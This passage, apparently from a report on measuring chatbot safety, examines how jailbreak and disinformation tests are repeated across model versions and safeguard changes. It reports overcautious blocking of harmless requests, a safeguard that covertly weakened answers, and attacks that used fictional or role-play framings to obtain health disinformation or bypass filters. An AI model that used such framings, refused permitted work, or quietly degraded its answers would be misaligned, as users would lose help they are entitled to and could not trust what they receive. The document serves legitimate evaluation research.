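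The researcher could instead repeat the test by sending the same prompts to the same snapshot. The answers will differ, so the researcher should check whether the two success rates differ by more than chance would normally explain. Getting 20 successes the second time instead of 15 would be unremarkable. If every answer has to match, the tester needs to run an open-weight model on their own computers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes free server software that can repeat answers exactly, even at temperatures above zero, but runs about 34% slower in that mode. Testers can't turn on such a mode in somebody else's app, where the model may also change without notice.

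Finally, the researcher could write new prompts about the ending and see whether they support the same conclusion. This check matters most to readers, who want to know how a product handles a kind of request, not just 100 particular sentences. *Killer Apps* and the McGill audit together come close to such a check on real chatbots. They used different prompts, testers and scoring, and both found Claude among the products most likely to refuse. But Meta AI assisted in 97% of responses in *Killer Apps* and failed in only 5% of runs in the McGill audit. Meta may have changed its filter in the months between the tests, or the filter may catch the McGill openings and miss the questions in *Killer Apps*. The agreement between two different methods strengthens the finding about Claude, but either figure for Meta AI could mislead if quoted without the details of its test.

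### What to record

A test that leaves out its conditions can't be repeated in any of these ways. A useful record includes:

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Dates | The date and time of every run, as well as the overall period |
| Snapshot | The exact model name, or whatever name the app showed for each answer |
| Route | Public app, company API or broker |
| Account type | New or used, free or paid, country, stated age, and whether memory was on |
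| Settings | Temperature, hidden instructions, length limit and web search, with actual values in place of "default" |
| Attempts | How many the tester planned, completed and discarded, and the rule for stopping |
| Prompts | Exact wording, language and order, plus the version and instructions of any attacker model |
| Rubric | The full text, the threshold for success, and who or what the judge was |
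| Raw answers | The complete text, including blocks and error messages, with a score for each answer |

Published studies vary in how much of this detail they report. Larsen lists the server software, the type of processor, the batch size and the seeds. The list also shows that one judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0 because nobody set one, which probably added to the disagreement between its labels. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their records lack some details of which answers went to which judge. Testers can easily save such details during a test but often can't recover them a year later.

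Testers who use a chatbot's app have the most conditions to record and the least control over them. Steel and colleagues point out that filters and routing may vary with the account, the region, the time of day and the amount of traffic. Since testers can't hold all of these constant, it makes sense to spread the runs over several days and alternate between products. If they test one chatbot only on a busy Monday and another only on a quiet Sunday, an effect of traffic may look like a difference in safety.

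### Publishing or withholding the prompts and answers

The record of a test is most useful when other people can read it, but a public archive of successful attacks would also help attackers. Larsen released the code and data, which carried fairly little risk because the requests came from public benchmarks and anyone can run the models. Salmani and Lewis published their method and overall results but withheld the prompts, the unsafe answers and the conversation logs, so another team would have to write its own prompts. Because the original study used only two prompts, though with many random seeds, that team couldn't tell whether a different result came from the new prompts or from a mistake in the original study.

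Withholding test material also leaves disputes unresolved, such as whether GAO's prompts to one company's chatbot had produced anything harmful. Readers who can't see any answers have to trust that the judge didn't count vague or useless ones as harmful.

Researchers have more reason to withhold some materials than others. An attacker learns nothing from a plain request such as "how do I make a bomb?", but publishing such requests can make future tests less reliable, because they may enter the training data of later models. The wording of an attack that still works is more dangerous, at least until the company fixes the weakness, and a correct set of instructions stays dangerous whatever the company does. There is rarely a good reason to withhold the rubric, the settings or the score for each run, because none of these helps anyone do harm.

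Several compromises fall between full release and secrecy:

- Publish part of the prompt set and keep the rest private, as the FORTRESS team did with about half of its prompts.
- Print excerpts with the dangerous details removed. Steel and colleagues show conversations about self-harm with the doses and toxicity figures blacked out.
- Give vetted researchers controlled access to the full record, under an agreement not to copy or share it.
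- Ask an independent expert to rescore a random sample of the private answers, and publish the level of agreement.
- Publish a digital fingerprint of the private files, so that anyone who later gets access can confirm that nobody has changed them.

Controlled access is probably the best choice for tests about weapons or suicide, because it lets outsiders repeat the whole analysis. But somebody has to store the files securely, decide who qualifies and handle requests for years after the study ends. A university or regulator could do this more easily than a newspaper, so a newspaper could deposit its transcripts with one of them. The host should admit both critics and supporters of the study, and should let companies see the transcripts of their own products. Nguyen and colleagues add that anyone who reviews harmful answers needs protection from unnecessary exposure, so a second reviewer might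 read a random sample instead of the whole archive.

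## The same prompts put to successive models

When a company releases a new model, a tester who kept the old prompts can send them again and compare the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou made this kind of comparison well known with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks, including 100 sensitive questions that the models should have declined. GPT-4 answered 21% of these questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 did the reverse, and its rate rose from 2% to 8%.

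Those versions are long out of date, but testers still use the method. The main difficulty is that something besides the model usually changes between the two tests, such as the topics, the scoring rule or the people who rate the answers. The tester has to work out how much of the difference in results comes from the model.

### Health disinformation in 2023 and 2025

In September 2023, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues asked five chatbots for articles falsely claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer (*Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, 2024). Each chatbot got 40 direct requests. The two that refused them all, Copilot and Claude, got another 80 indirect ones. Half of these presented the article as fiction (fictionalisation), and half told the chatbot to play a role, such as a doctor who believes the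 claim (characterisation).

In a follow-up study, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (2026), Modi, Alex and colleagues took 90 prompts on six false claims from the earlier research and sent them to the successors of the five chatbots and to Grok. They ran the tests on 27–30 November 2025, using the public apps with default settings and a new session for each prompt. The table shows how many requests produced disinformation.

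| Product (model in 2025) | Direct, September 2023 | Direct, November 2025 | Characterisation, 2025 | Fictionalisation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 40 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro), formerly Bard | 37 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 0 of 40 | 14 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
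| Meta AI (Llama 4), compared with Llama 2 on HuggingChat | 36 of 40 | 14 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | – | 19 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

ChatGPT and Gemini went from complying with almost all direct requests to complying with none, and Claude still complied with none. Copilot refused everything in September 2023, including the 80 indirect prompts, but in 2025 it produced disinformation for nearly half of the direct requests and 46 of the 60 indirect ones.

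Gemini and Claude had the same result on direct requests, but over all 90 prompts Gemini produced disinformation 58 times, slightly more than Grok (54), which had the worst record on direct requests. Grok was the only product that produced disinformation less often with one of the indirect framings than with direct requests.

One researcher, Alex, sent all the prompts while another, Modi, supervised. Both then coded the answers independently, with a third person available to settle disagreements, and they agreed on all 540 answers. This suggests that the categories were clear, but Alex would have known which product had written each answer. Knowing this probably matters little for results as extreme as 0 of 30 and 30 of 30, but it could matter more for Copilot and Grok, whose answers to direct requests were mixed.

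The comparison with 2023 needs more caution than the 2025 results themselves, because the September 2023 test covered only two of the six claims. If the 2025 prompts were divided equally among the claims, 20 of the 30 direct requests concerned claims that the earlier test did not cover. All 14 of Copilot's failures could in principle be among those 20.

The two studies also treated disclaimers differently. Modi and colleagues did not count an answer as disinformation if it clearly stated that the content was inaccurate. In 2023, ChatGPT had added disclaimers to 37 of its 40 articles, advising that the content was fictional or that the reader should check it with a doctor. Menz and colleagues still counted these articles, which was reasonable because anyone could delete a note at the end. Under Modi and colleagues' rule, some of the 37 might not have counted, and ChatGPT's starting point could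 have been well below 40 of 40. Its improvement is probably real, because Modi and colleagues describe its 2025 behaviour as consistent refusal, but the drop from 100% to zero may overstate it.

The choice of baseline matters most for Copilot, which got much worse after September 2023 but may not have got worse at all after December. Menz and colleagues repeated their test with fewer prompts in December 2023, 12 weeks after the first round. Copilot now complied with direct requests about sunscreen and the alkaline diet, and about two added topics, the false claims that vaccines cause autism and that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. ChatGPT, by contrast, now refused direct requests on the original two topics, although indirect ones still worked. Both products were still running GPT-4, so both changes had begun before a new model arrived.

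Google replaced Bard's model, PaLM 2, with Gemini Pro during those 12 weeks, but Bard still complied with direct requests on the original two topics. Behaviour on those topics changed in two other products, even though their model names stayed the same.

The follow-up also gives a partial baseline for Gemini's responses to indirect prompts. Even when prompted indirectly, Gemini Pro refused to produce the claims about vaccines and hydroxychloroquine in December 2023 and the claim that sugar causes cancer in February 2024. By November 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro complied with every characterisation prompt, including those on these three subjects. Gemini therefore seems to have become easier to get around with indirect prompts on half of the topics, while its handling of direct requests improved. The earlier test used only a few attempts per topic, but chance is unlikely to explain a change from no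 compliance to full compliance.

Two of the products also changed hosts. The researchers reached Llama 2 through HuggingChat and Llama 4 through Meta AI, so that row of the table compares two different products as well as two models. Claude moved from a service called Poe to Anthropic's own site, but Menz and colleagues had already tested Claude 2 on Anthropic's site in 2023 and got similar refusals. They could also get disinformation from Llama 2 on Poe. Claude's refusals therefore evidently came from the model rather than Poe, so its two zeros are the most comparable pair of results in the study.

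### Two generations of models and two panels of raters

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, researchers at Appen, a company that supplies training data for AI, kept the topics constant by sending the same 726 prompts to four models and later to their four successors. Twenty-six people with experience of attacking models wrote the prompts, which ask for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Each prompt that includes an image also has a text-only version. Every model answered each prompt once, through its API.

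Human raters then scored each answer from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"), without knowing which model had written it. According to the paper's text, the attack success rate rose by 8 percentage points for OpenAI's models and 10 for Anthropic's. It fell by 7 for Mistral's Pixtral models and 5 for Alibaba's Qwen models.

These changes don't match the success rates in the paper's main text. There, GPT-4o's rate is 6.7% on prompts with images and 4.3% on text alone, while GPT-5's rates are 27.4% and 26.2%. By those figures, the rate rose by about 21 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, not 8. Claude's would have risen by at least 16 points, not 10.

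The appendix gives different rates for the first generation from those in the main text, including 19% for GPT-4o and 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the stated changes match the appendix. The appendix is probably right, because its rates also fit the paper's count of individual ratings, although the count gives a slightly higher 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A reader who copied the rates from the main text would report that OpenAI's models had become almost five times as easy to attack, while the appendix shows an increase of about two-fifths.

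Even the appendix figures depend on a very low threshold for success. They match the share of ratings above "not at all harmful", so an attack gets some credit whenever a rater finds the answer "mildly harmful", which the scale defines as a minor, negligible impact. The ratings table allows a stricter count:

| Models | Rated at least "mildly harmful" | Rated at least "moderately harmful" |
|---|---|---|
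| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

With the stricter threshold, OpenAI's models improved slightly instead of getting worse, and Claude's rate still rose, but by 2.5 points instead of 8 or 10. "Extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% for GPT-4o to 1.4% for GPT-5, while "mildly harmful" ones rose from 4.0% to 13.9%.

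Seventeen people rated the first generation's answers and 12 rated the second's. The paper's analysis lists 29 participants, so apparently nobody rated both. The number of ratings per answer fell from about 16 (47,408 ratings of 2,904 answers) to 12 (34,848 ratings of another 2,904).

Having fewer ratings makes the result a little noisier but doesn't bias a share of ratings up or down. It would have biased the result if one harmful rating had been enough to count an answer as a success. Suppose each rater has an independent 5% chance of marking a harmless answer as harmful. At least one of 16 raters would then do so for 56% of harmless answers, compared with 46% for 12 raters. The newer models would appear ten points safer just because fewer people had rated their answers.

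The change of raters is harder to dismiss. If the second panel was quicker to call a doubtful answer mildly harmful, that alone would make GPT-5 look worse than GPT-4o. Differences between the panels can't explain everything, since "mildly harmful" ratings rose sharply for GPT and Claude but fell slightly for Qwen. Still, a model's score depends more on who rates it when many of its answers are borderline.

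The researchers' statistical model adjusts for differences in strictness between individual raters. After that adjustment, GPT-5's answers are still rated more harmful than GPT-4o's on prompts with images, though less harmful on text alone. But the model assumes that the two panels differ only by chance, like random groups from the same pool, which may not hold if they were trained or instructed differently. Appen could test this with little extra work, because the old answers still exist. The 12 newer raters could score a few hundred of them, mixed in with new ones, to measure any difference in strictness directly.

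The largest change between the generations was in how the models declined requests. Raters flagged generic refusals, such as "I can't help with that", separately from other harmless answers. These refusals fell from 62.8% of the ratings for GPT-4o to 0.4% for GPT-5, and from 12.9% to 1.4% for Claude. A change in how raters used the flag can't fully explain the drop, since the second panel applied it to about 40% of the ratings for Qwen Omni. In the bookshop example, the old chatbot would have said it couldn't discuss the ending, while the new one would talk pleasantly about detective fiction without naming the gardener.

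This fits OpenAI's move from hard refusals to safe completions with GPT-5. A program that measured safety by counting stock refusal phrases would have recorded a sharp drop, even though fewer answers were seriously harmful. Most of Claude's harmless answers in both generations were not generic refusals, so the paper's own counts don't support its claim that Claude's low harm scores come from a high refusal rate.

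"Successor" is also a rather loose term here. Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large differ in size as well as age, and Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni are different kinds of model. The study usefully shows what a customer who switched models would have encountered, but it can't separate the effect of newer safety training from that of a bigger model.

### Two versions of Gemini, one release apart

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash while the McGill audit was under way. Steel and colleagues had already tested the older version, Gemini 3 Flash, through the API, so they repeated the whole API test on the new one. They kept the same targets, languages, attacker model and judge, but the attacker's messages again varied from run to run.

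This comparison is better controlled than the other two because the versions were one release apart, the same judge scored both, and each had 60 valid runs. The attacker succeeded in 58% of runs against the older version and 62% against the newer one. Steel and colleagues call this no change overall, but they report large changes within the overall result.

The last column of the table gives the result of Fisher's exact test, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions were equally vulnerable.

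| Runs compared | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35 of 60 | 37 of 60 | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 0.036 |
| Cyberbullying | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.015 |
| Terrorism, English only | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Fake intimate images | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | – |
| All English | 17 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 0.17 |
| All French | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 0.44 |

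The overall difference is 3.3 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.583 × 0.417/60 + 0.617 × 0.383/60), or about 8.9 points, so the 95% interval is 3.3 ± 17.5. The newer version could be anywhere from about 14 points safer to about 21 points less safe than the older one. It is therefore fair to report "no detectable change" but not "no change", because the test could easily have missed a rise or fall of ten points.

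In the cyberbullying test, the attacker succeeded in all six runs on one version and one of six on the other. Seven successes can be distributed among 12 runs in 792 ways, and 12 of those give six successes to one version and one to the other. If the versions were equally vulnerable, a split this uneven would happen by chance in 12/792 of cases, or about 1.5%.

Taken alone, that would usually count as a significant result. But the audit had six harm categories, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that a large gap will appear by chance. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. That gives 0.05/6, or 0.0083, and neither 0.015 nor 0.036 is below it. Equivalently, multiplying each probability by six gives 0.09 for cyberbullying and 0.22 for self-harm, both above 0.05.

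Even these corrected figures slightly overstate the evidence. The exact test treats every run as independent, but all the cyberbullying runs had the same target, tried three times in each of two languages. They show at most that one kind of request became easier, which may not be true of cyberbullying in general. The English-only terrorism result is weaker still, because English could have been singled out after the results were known.

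The newer version offered a crisis helpline or similar resource in nine of its 12 self-harm runs, compared with two of 12 for the older one. Along with the drop in successful attacks, this is some evidence that the newer version is more careful about self-harm. But the two measures are related, because a run ended as soon as the attack succeeded. The attack succeeded in ten of the older version's 12 runs, so that version may have had fewer turns in which to mention a helpline.

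Steel and colleagues interpret the flat total as the average of large movements in opposite directions. They may well be right, but the safest use of the category results is to decide what to test next. Another 30 runs on each version for self-harm and cyberbullying would show whether the reversals are real, and would cost a few dollars at most at the audit's prices. These runs have to happen while Google still offers the older version, because nobody outside the company can test a model after Google withdraws it.

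The changes by language are uncertain too. The older version was about equally vulnerable in English and French, while the newer one was much more vulnerable in English. Steel and colleagues conclude that the language gap is specific to one release, not general to Gemini. The 20-point rise in English has a margin of error of about 23 points, so the gap may partly be noise. Either way, a tester shouldn't assume that a language gap in one version will appear in the next.

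### GPT-4o and GPT-5

In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5 with its predecessor, GPT-4o. The 120 prompts covered self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*). *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025), in The Guardian, reported that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of the prompts (53%) and GPT-4o to 52 (43%).

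Futurism describes some prompts on which the two models differed. GPT-4o declined to write a fictional suicide note, and GPT-5 agreed. When asked about methods of self-harm, GPT-4o told the user to get help, while GPT-5 gave a list. These examples show that GPT-5 failed on some requests that GPT-4o had handled properly, but not how often the reverse happened.

The number of reversals decides how strong the evidence is. Since both models got the same prompts, only the prompts on which they differed can favour one model over the other. GPT-5's total is 11 higher, and there are many ways to reach that difference:

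| Only GPT-5 gave a harmful answer | Only GPT-4o did | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 prompts | 0 prompts | 0.001 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.04 |
| 31 | 20 | About 0.16 |

In the first case, GPT-5 would almost certainly be worse on these prompts. In the last, sending the prompts again could easily have reversed which model did worse. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the published totals and needs the paired results for each prompt. Without them, the reader has to treat the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, and the 9-point difference then has a margin of error of nearly 13 points.

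CCDH's results for GPT-4o also varied between tests. For *Fake friend*, a report from earlier in 2025, CCDH repeatedly sent prompts about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse to ChatGPT's API and judged 638 of 1,200 answers (53%) harmful. A note in CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* identifies the model in that test as GPT-4o. In the later test GPT-4o scored 43%, a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5, though the prompts may have differed between the two tests. Comparing GPT-5's result with the earlier 53% therefore can't show that nothing had changed, and neither percentage can be treated as a fixed property of GPT-4o.

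OpenAI objected that the researchers had tested the API instead of ChatGPT and that the results missed an update to GPT-5 in early October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%. If so, the figures for GPT-5 were already out of date when the newspapers printed them. The objection doesn't undermine the researchers' comparison, which was between the two API versions.

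### What carries over to the next version

The most durable finding in these studies is which developers' models rank at the extremes. Claude, GPT, Qwen and Pixtral ranked in that order in both generations of the Appen study. Four families would keep the same order by chance only one time in 24. Claude also produced no health disinformation in 2023 or 2025, and it had strong results in *Killer Apps* and the McGill audit. The pattern probably reflects a lasting feature of how Anthropic trains its models.

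But that is one developer, and its record was not perfectly stable either. Claude's rate rose between the two Appen tests under both the loose and strict thresholds. In RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 behaved almost exactly like 4.5, but that similarity did not predict the behavior of 4.7, which refused many more harmless biology questions.

A developer's record seems much less reliable away from the extremes. A parent who chose a chatbot based on the September 2023 results on health disinformation would have trusted Copilot and avoided ChatGPT, but by November 2025 that would have been the wrong choice for the same kind of request. A bad record can also improve quickly, so it would be unfair to judge ChatGPT now by its 40 articles.

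Results for particular kinds of prompt are the least likely to hold for the next model. In the Appen study, GPT-4o was over three times as vulnerable to text-only prompts as to prompts with images (30% against 9%), but GPT-5 was about equally vulnerable to both. Gemini began refusing direct requests for health disinformation, but not the same requests framed as a role or a story. A tester who dropped the indirect prompts because an earlier version had resisted them would have missed Gemini's worst results.

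Old failures are useful as a list of things to test again. The attacker got help with fake intimate images in all six runs against each Gemini version, so that is an obvious place to start when testing the next version. A tester should also send the rest of the old prompts, including those that every earlier model refused, because Copilot once had a perfect record and later lost it.

The best time to compare two versions is during the weeks or months when the API offers both, because the same judges can then score both sets of answers together. Neither the health disinformation study nor the Appen study compared its versions this way.

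## Safeguard changes under an unchanged model name

A tester who sends the same prompts to the same model name may still be testing a different product each month. The name usually identifies the trained model, but a company can change almost everything around that model without renaming it:

- Filters. The company can retrain a safety classifier or move its threshold, so that it blocks prompts it used to allow, or the reverse.
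- Hidden instructions. The bookshop could add a line forbidding any mention of greenhouses, and its chatbot would be stricter with the next customer.
- Routing. The company can choose a new fallback model or send more traffic to a smaller one.
- Account rules. ChatGPT's age estimates, which began in January 2026, changed what some existing users could see.

Account rules can give two testers different results on the same day. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe one such rule for Claude Fable 5.1. If a developer edits an early message in a saved conversation and sends it back with the model's later reasoning, accounts created since 31 August 2026 get an error by default, while older accounts get an answer. Misuse testers who replay altered conversations could easily run into this rule.

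Testing a fixed snapshot through the API protects against only one of these problems, a change in the model itself.

### Claude Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Claude Fable 5 is an unusually well-documented example because its safeguards changed several times in two months and Anthropic publicly explained most of the changes.

Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). Flagged requests, including most of those about biology and chemistry, fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice. The company reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of all sessions.

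Another safeguard, against requests for help building leading AI models, operated without notice. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the original description from Anthropic's safety report. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or applying a small amount of extra training. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

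Researchers and developers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics thought a tool should either do what the user asked or tell them it wouldn't. On 10 June, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason.

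Anthropic explained why it hid the safeguard in a statement to developers, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and cause very few false positives. This is an advantage, but anyone testing the product can't tell a weakened answer from the best one the model can give. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new behaviour on 11 June, two days after launch.

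On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5, which barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

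Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic calls this kind of overblocking a "safety margin". The classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that an attacker who gets slightly past it still reaches nothing dangerous. A tester who measured over-refusal on coding tasks in June and July would probably have found an increase under the same model name.

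When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, the new model replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable's blocked biology requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that it did better than Opus 4.8 on all of the company's life sciences evaluations, by 10.2 percentage points on one set of organic chemistry tasks. A biology question that triggered a fallback in both June and August could therefore get a more expert answer the second time. A tester would have to judge the final answers to detect this change, which might be large, because the number of fallbacks would stay the same.

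On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results became much more likely to reach Fable, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

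Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that it would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions, but does not give the baseline. This is probably the August improvement again, measured from the June launch, since Anthropic also used Fable 5 "at launch" as the baseline when it described 5.1's false positives. But a reader could take it for a second cut on top of the August one, which would leave about 2% of the original fallbacks (0.15 × 0.15) instead of 15%.

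Fable 5 is still available, and Anthropic's reference page for it, *Claude Fable 5*, lists it as a legacy model that the company won't retire before 9 June 2027. A tester can therefore request the same model by name for at least a year after its release, but not with the filters it had in June.

### The audit of health questions

Adiniaev and colleagues carried out their audit in the four days between the launch and the suspension. They took 500 questions from HealthSearchQA, a public collection of 3,173 health questions of the kind people type into search engines. They entered each one once into the Claude website, in a new chat with default settings. Adiniaev and colleagues sorted the responses into three groups:

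| What happened | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fable's classifier sent the question to Opus 4.8 before any answer appeared | 243 | 48.6% |
| Fable answered in full | 236 | 47.2% |
| Fable began an answer and a safety interruption stopped it | 21 | 4.2% |

It would be wrong to report the 48.6% fallback rate as a refusal rate, because the researchers didn't record what Opus 4.8 did with the 243 questions. It could have answered them all, or declined them all and left nearly half of the audit's questions unanswered. Anthropic intended something much closer to the first outcome, but the audit doesn't show whether that happened. The 21 interrupted answers may be more worrying, because a reader could see a medical claim without the qualification that should have followed it.

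The figure isn't quite an over-refusal rate either, because nobody independently checked that the questions were as harmless as they look. Seventy-three of them touched on sensitive subjects such as emergencies or mental health.

Some of the results suggest that the filter reacted to medical vocabulary. It rerouted 27 of the 30 questions containing the word "cancer", but only one of 55 about diagnosis or treatment. It also rerouted a question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips, while Fable fully answered the same question about high blood pressure. The audit submitted each question only once, so chance could explain a single pair like that. Chance is less likely to explain the broader pattern, but the words and the subjects vary together, so the audit can't show which triggered the filter.

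### Comparing 48.6% with "under 5%"

The audit's result is compatible with Anthropic's claim that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, because Anthropic counted sessions of every kind, most of which probably had nothing to do with medicine. If one session in 20 consisted of a single health question like those in the audit, fallbacks on those questions would affect about 2.4% of all sessions (0.05 × 0.486). If no other subject triggered the classifiers, such sessions could make up as much as a tenth of the total before the overall rate reached 5%.

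One figure also counts sessions while the other counts prompts. This doesn't help explain the gap, because counting by session generally gives a higher rate. If each prompt had an independent 5% chance of triggering a fallback, about 40% of ten-prompt sessions would include at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The range of subjects is therefore the likelier explanation. Anthropic could have made the comparison possible by publishing a separate rate for health questions, which would also have been more useful to patients than an average that includes programmers.

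### Correcting the alphabetical sample

The researchers had to type every question by hand before the model became unavailable, so they used the first 500 in alphabetical order. That isn't a random sample, because the first word of a question is related to what it asks. Questions about prognosis or severity, such as whether a condition is curable, made up 32% of the sample but 13.4% of the full collection. Definition questions made up 55.2% of the sample and 71.6% of the collection.

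To correct for this, Adiniaev and colleagues used direct standardisation. They multiplied the fallback rate for each type of question by that type's share of the full collection and added up the results:

1. Definition questions had a fallback rate of 49.6%, so they contribute 0.716 × 49.6, or 35.5 percentage points.
2. Prognosis and severity questions had a rate of 63.1%, and contribute 0.134 × 63.1, or 8.5 points.
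3. The remaining types bring the total to 48.8%.

Doing the same with medical specialties instead of question types gives 47.5%. Both results are very close to the original 48.6% because the sample had too many of the types with the highest rate and too many of those with the lowest, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

The correction is weakest for questions about symptoms and causes, which make up 8.4% of the full collection but appeared only seven times in the sample. But the corrected total would be about 44% if the classifier never rerouted such questions and about 52% if it always did, so the main result changes little either way. The correction also assumes that definition questions from early in the alphabet are typical of later ones, which nobody has tested.

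### What the audit describes now

The audit appeared on 7 October, nearly four months after the test. By then, Anthropic had changed Fable 5's filters at least twice. The July change concerned cybersecurity, so it may have had little effect on health questions, but the August change targeted them. If the 85% reduction applied equally to these 500 questions, the fallback rate would now be about 7%. The actual rate could be lower, because Anthropic singled out everyday health questions as an area of improvement, or higher, because the company measured the reduction on its own mix of requests.

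Adiniaev and colleagues describe 48.6% as a measurement of the June deployment, not a lasting property of Fable 5. They point out that sending the questions again would test different safeguards, so a new result couldn't show whether the first was reliable. Nobody outside Anthropic can now repeat the original test, even though the model is still on sale. The audit remains useful as a record of how the June filters treated patients' questions, and as a baseline for testing the same 500 questions today.

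### Changes at other companies

OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 also kept the model's name. Because OpenAI had documented the update, readers could work out that the Center for Countering Digital Hate's results applied to the earlier version.

In late 2023, Copilot stopped refusing direct requests for health disinformation while still running GPT-4. This change was harder to interpret because the answers from before and after can't show whether Microsoft had changed a filter, the hidden instructions or the version of GPT-4.

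Companies also announce improvements in response to bad publicity, usually with little detail. The four companies in GAO's covert tests did this, but a reader who doesn't know what changed or when can't tell whether the improvements would have stopped GAO's investigators.

### What an outside tester can detect

A fixed prompt set can reveal a large change quickly. If a tester had sent 30 of the audit's health questions to Fable 5 every week, about 15 would have triggered a fallback each week in June, and perhaps two or three after 7 August. That drop is far too large to be due to chance.

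The results can also suggest what changed. If questions about cancer stop triggering fallbacks while questions about hacking still do, the company has probably changed its biology filter. The API helps by returning a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", when it blocks a request. Testers should save that category rather than rely on the accompanying explanation, which may change, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. To check their own methods, they can also send the prompts to an open-weight model on their own computer. If that model's score changes too, the scoring has probably changed.

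Hidden safeguards are much harder to find. Fable's original safeguard on AI development affected 0.03% of traffic, so a tester who sent 500 typical requests would have had only about a 14% chance of triggering it even once (1 − 0.9997⁵⁰⁰). The tester would then have seen a mediocre answer, which models often produce without any interference. A specialist who sent many requests about building AI models would have had a better chance, but would still have needed an unweakened version of Fable for comparison. The critics in June learned about the safeguard from a paragraph in a 319-page report, and might never have known about it otherwise.

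Only the company can confirm whether it retrained a filter or just moved the threshold, whether every user got the change, and exactly when it took effect. A tester who gets different results on Monday and Friday may have found an update, a trial on some accounts or a new routing rule.

### What change logs and version labels would add

Anthropic keeps one public change log for developers and another, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), for its apps. Neither gives a tester a usable history of Fable 5's safeguards:

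| Change | Developer log | App log |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 June: the AI-development safeguard becomes visible | No entry | No entry |
| 12 June: suspension | No entry | Entry |
| 1 July: return with a new classifier | Entry for the return only, with a link | Entry for the return only, with a link |
| 24 July: blocked biology requests go to Opus 5 | Entry for Opus 5, not for the switch | Entry for Opus 5, not for the switch |
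| 7 August: retrained biology classifier | No entry | No entry |

Anthropic announced all of these changes elsewhere, but to learn about them all, a tester had to follow the company's blog posts, its statements to journalists and the revisions to a long safety report. The developer log for 7 August has entries on spending limits and on loading skills from GitHub, but none on the change that had just made a filter about 85% less likely to divert biology questions.

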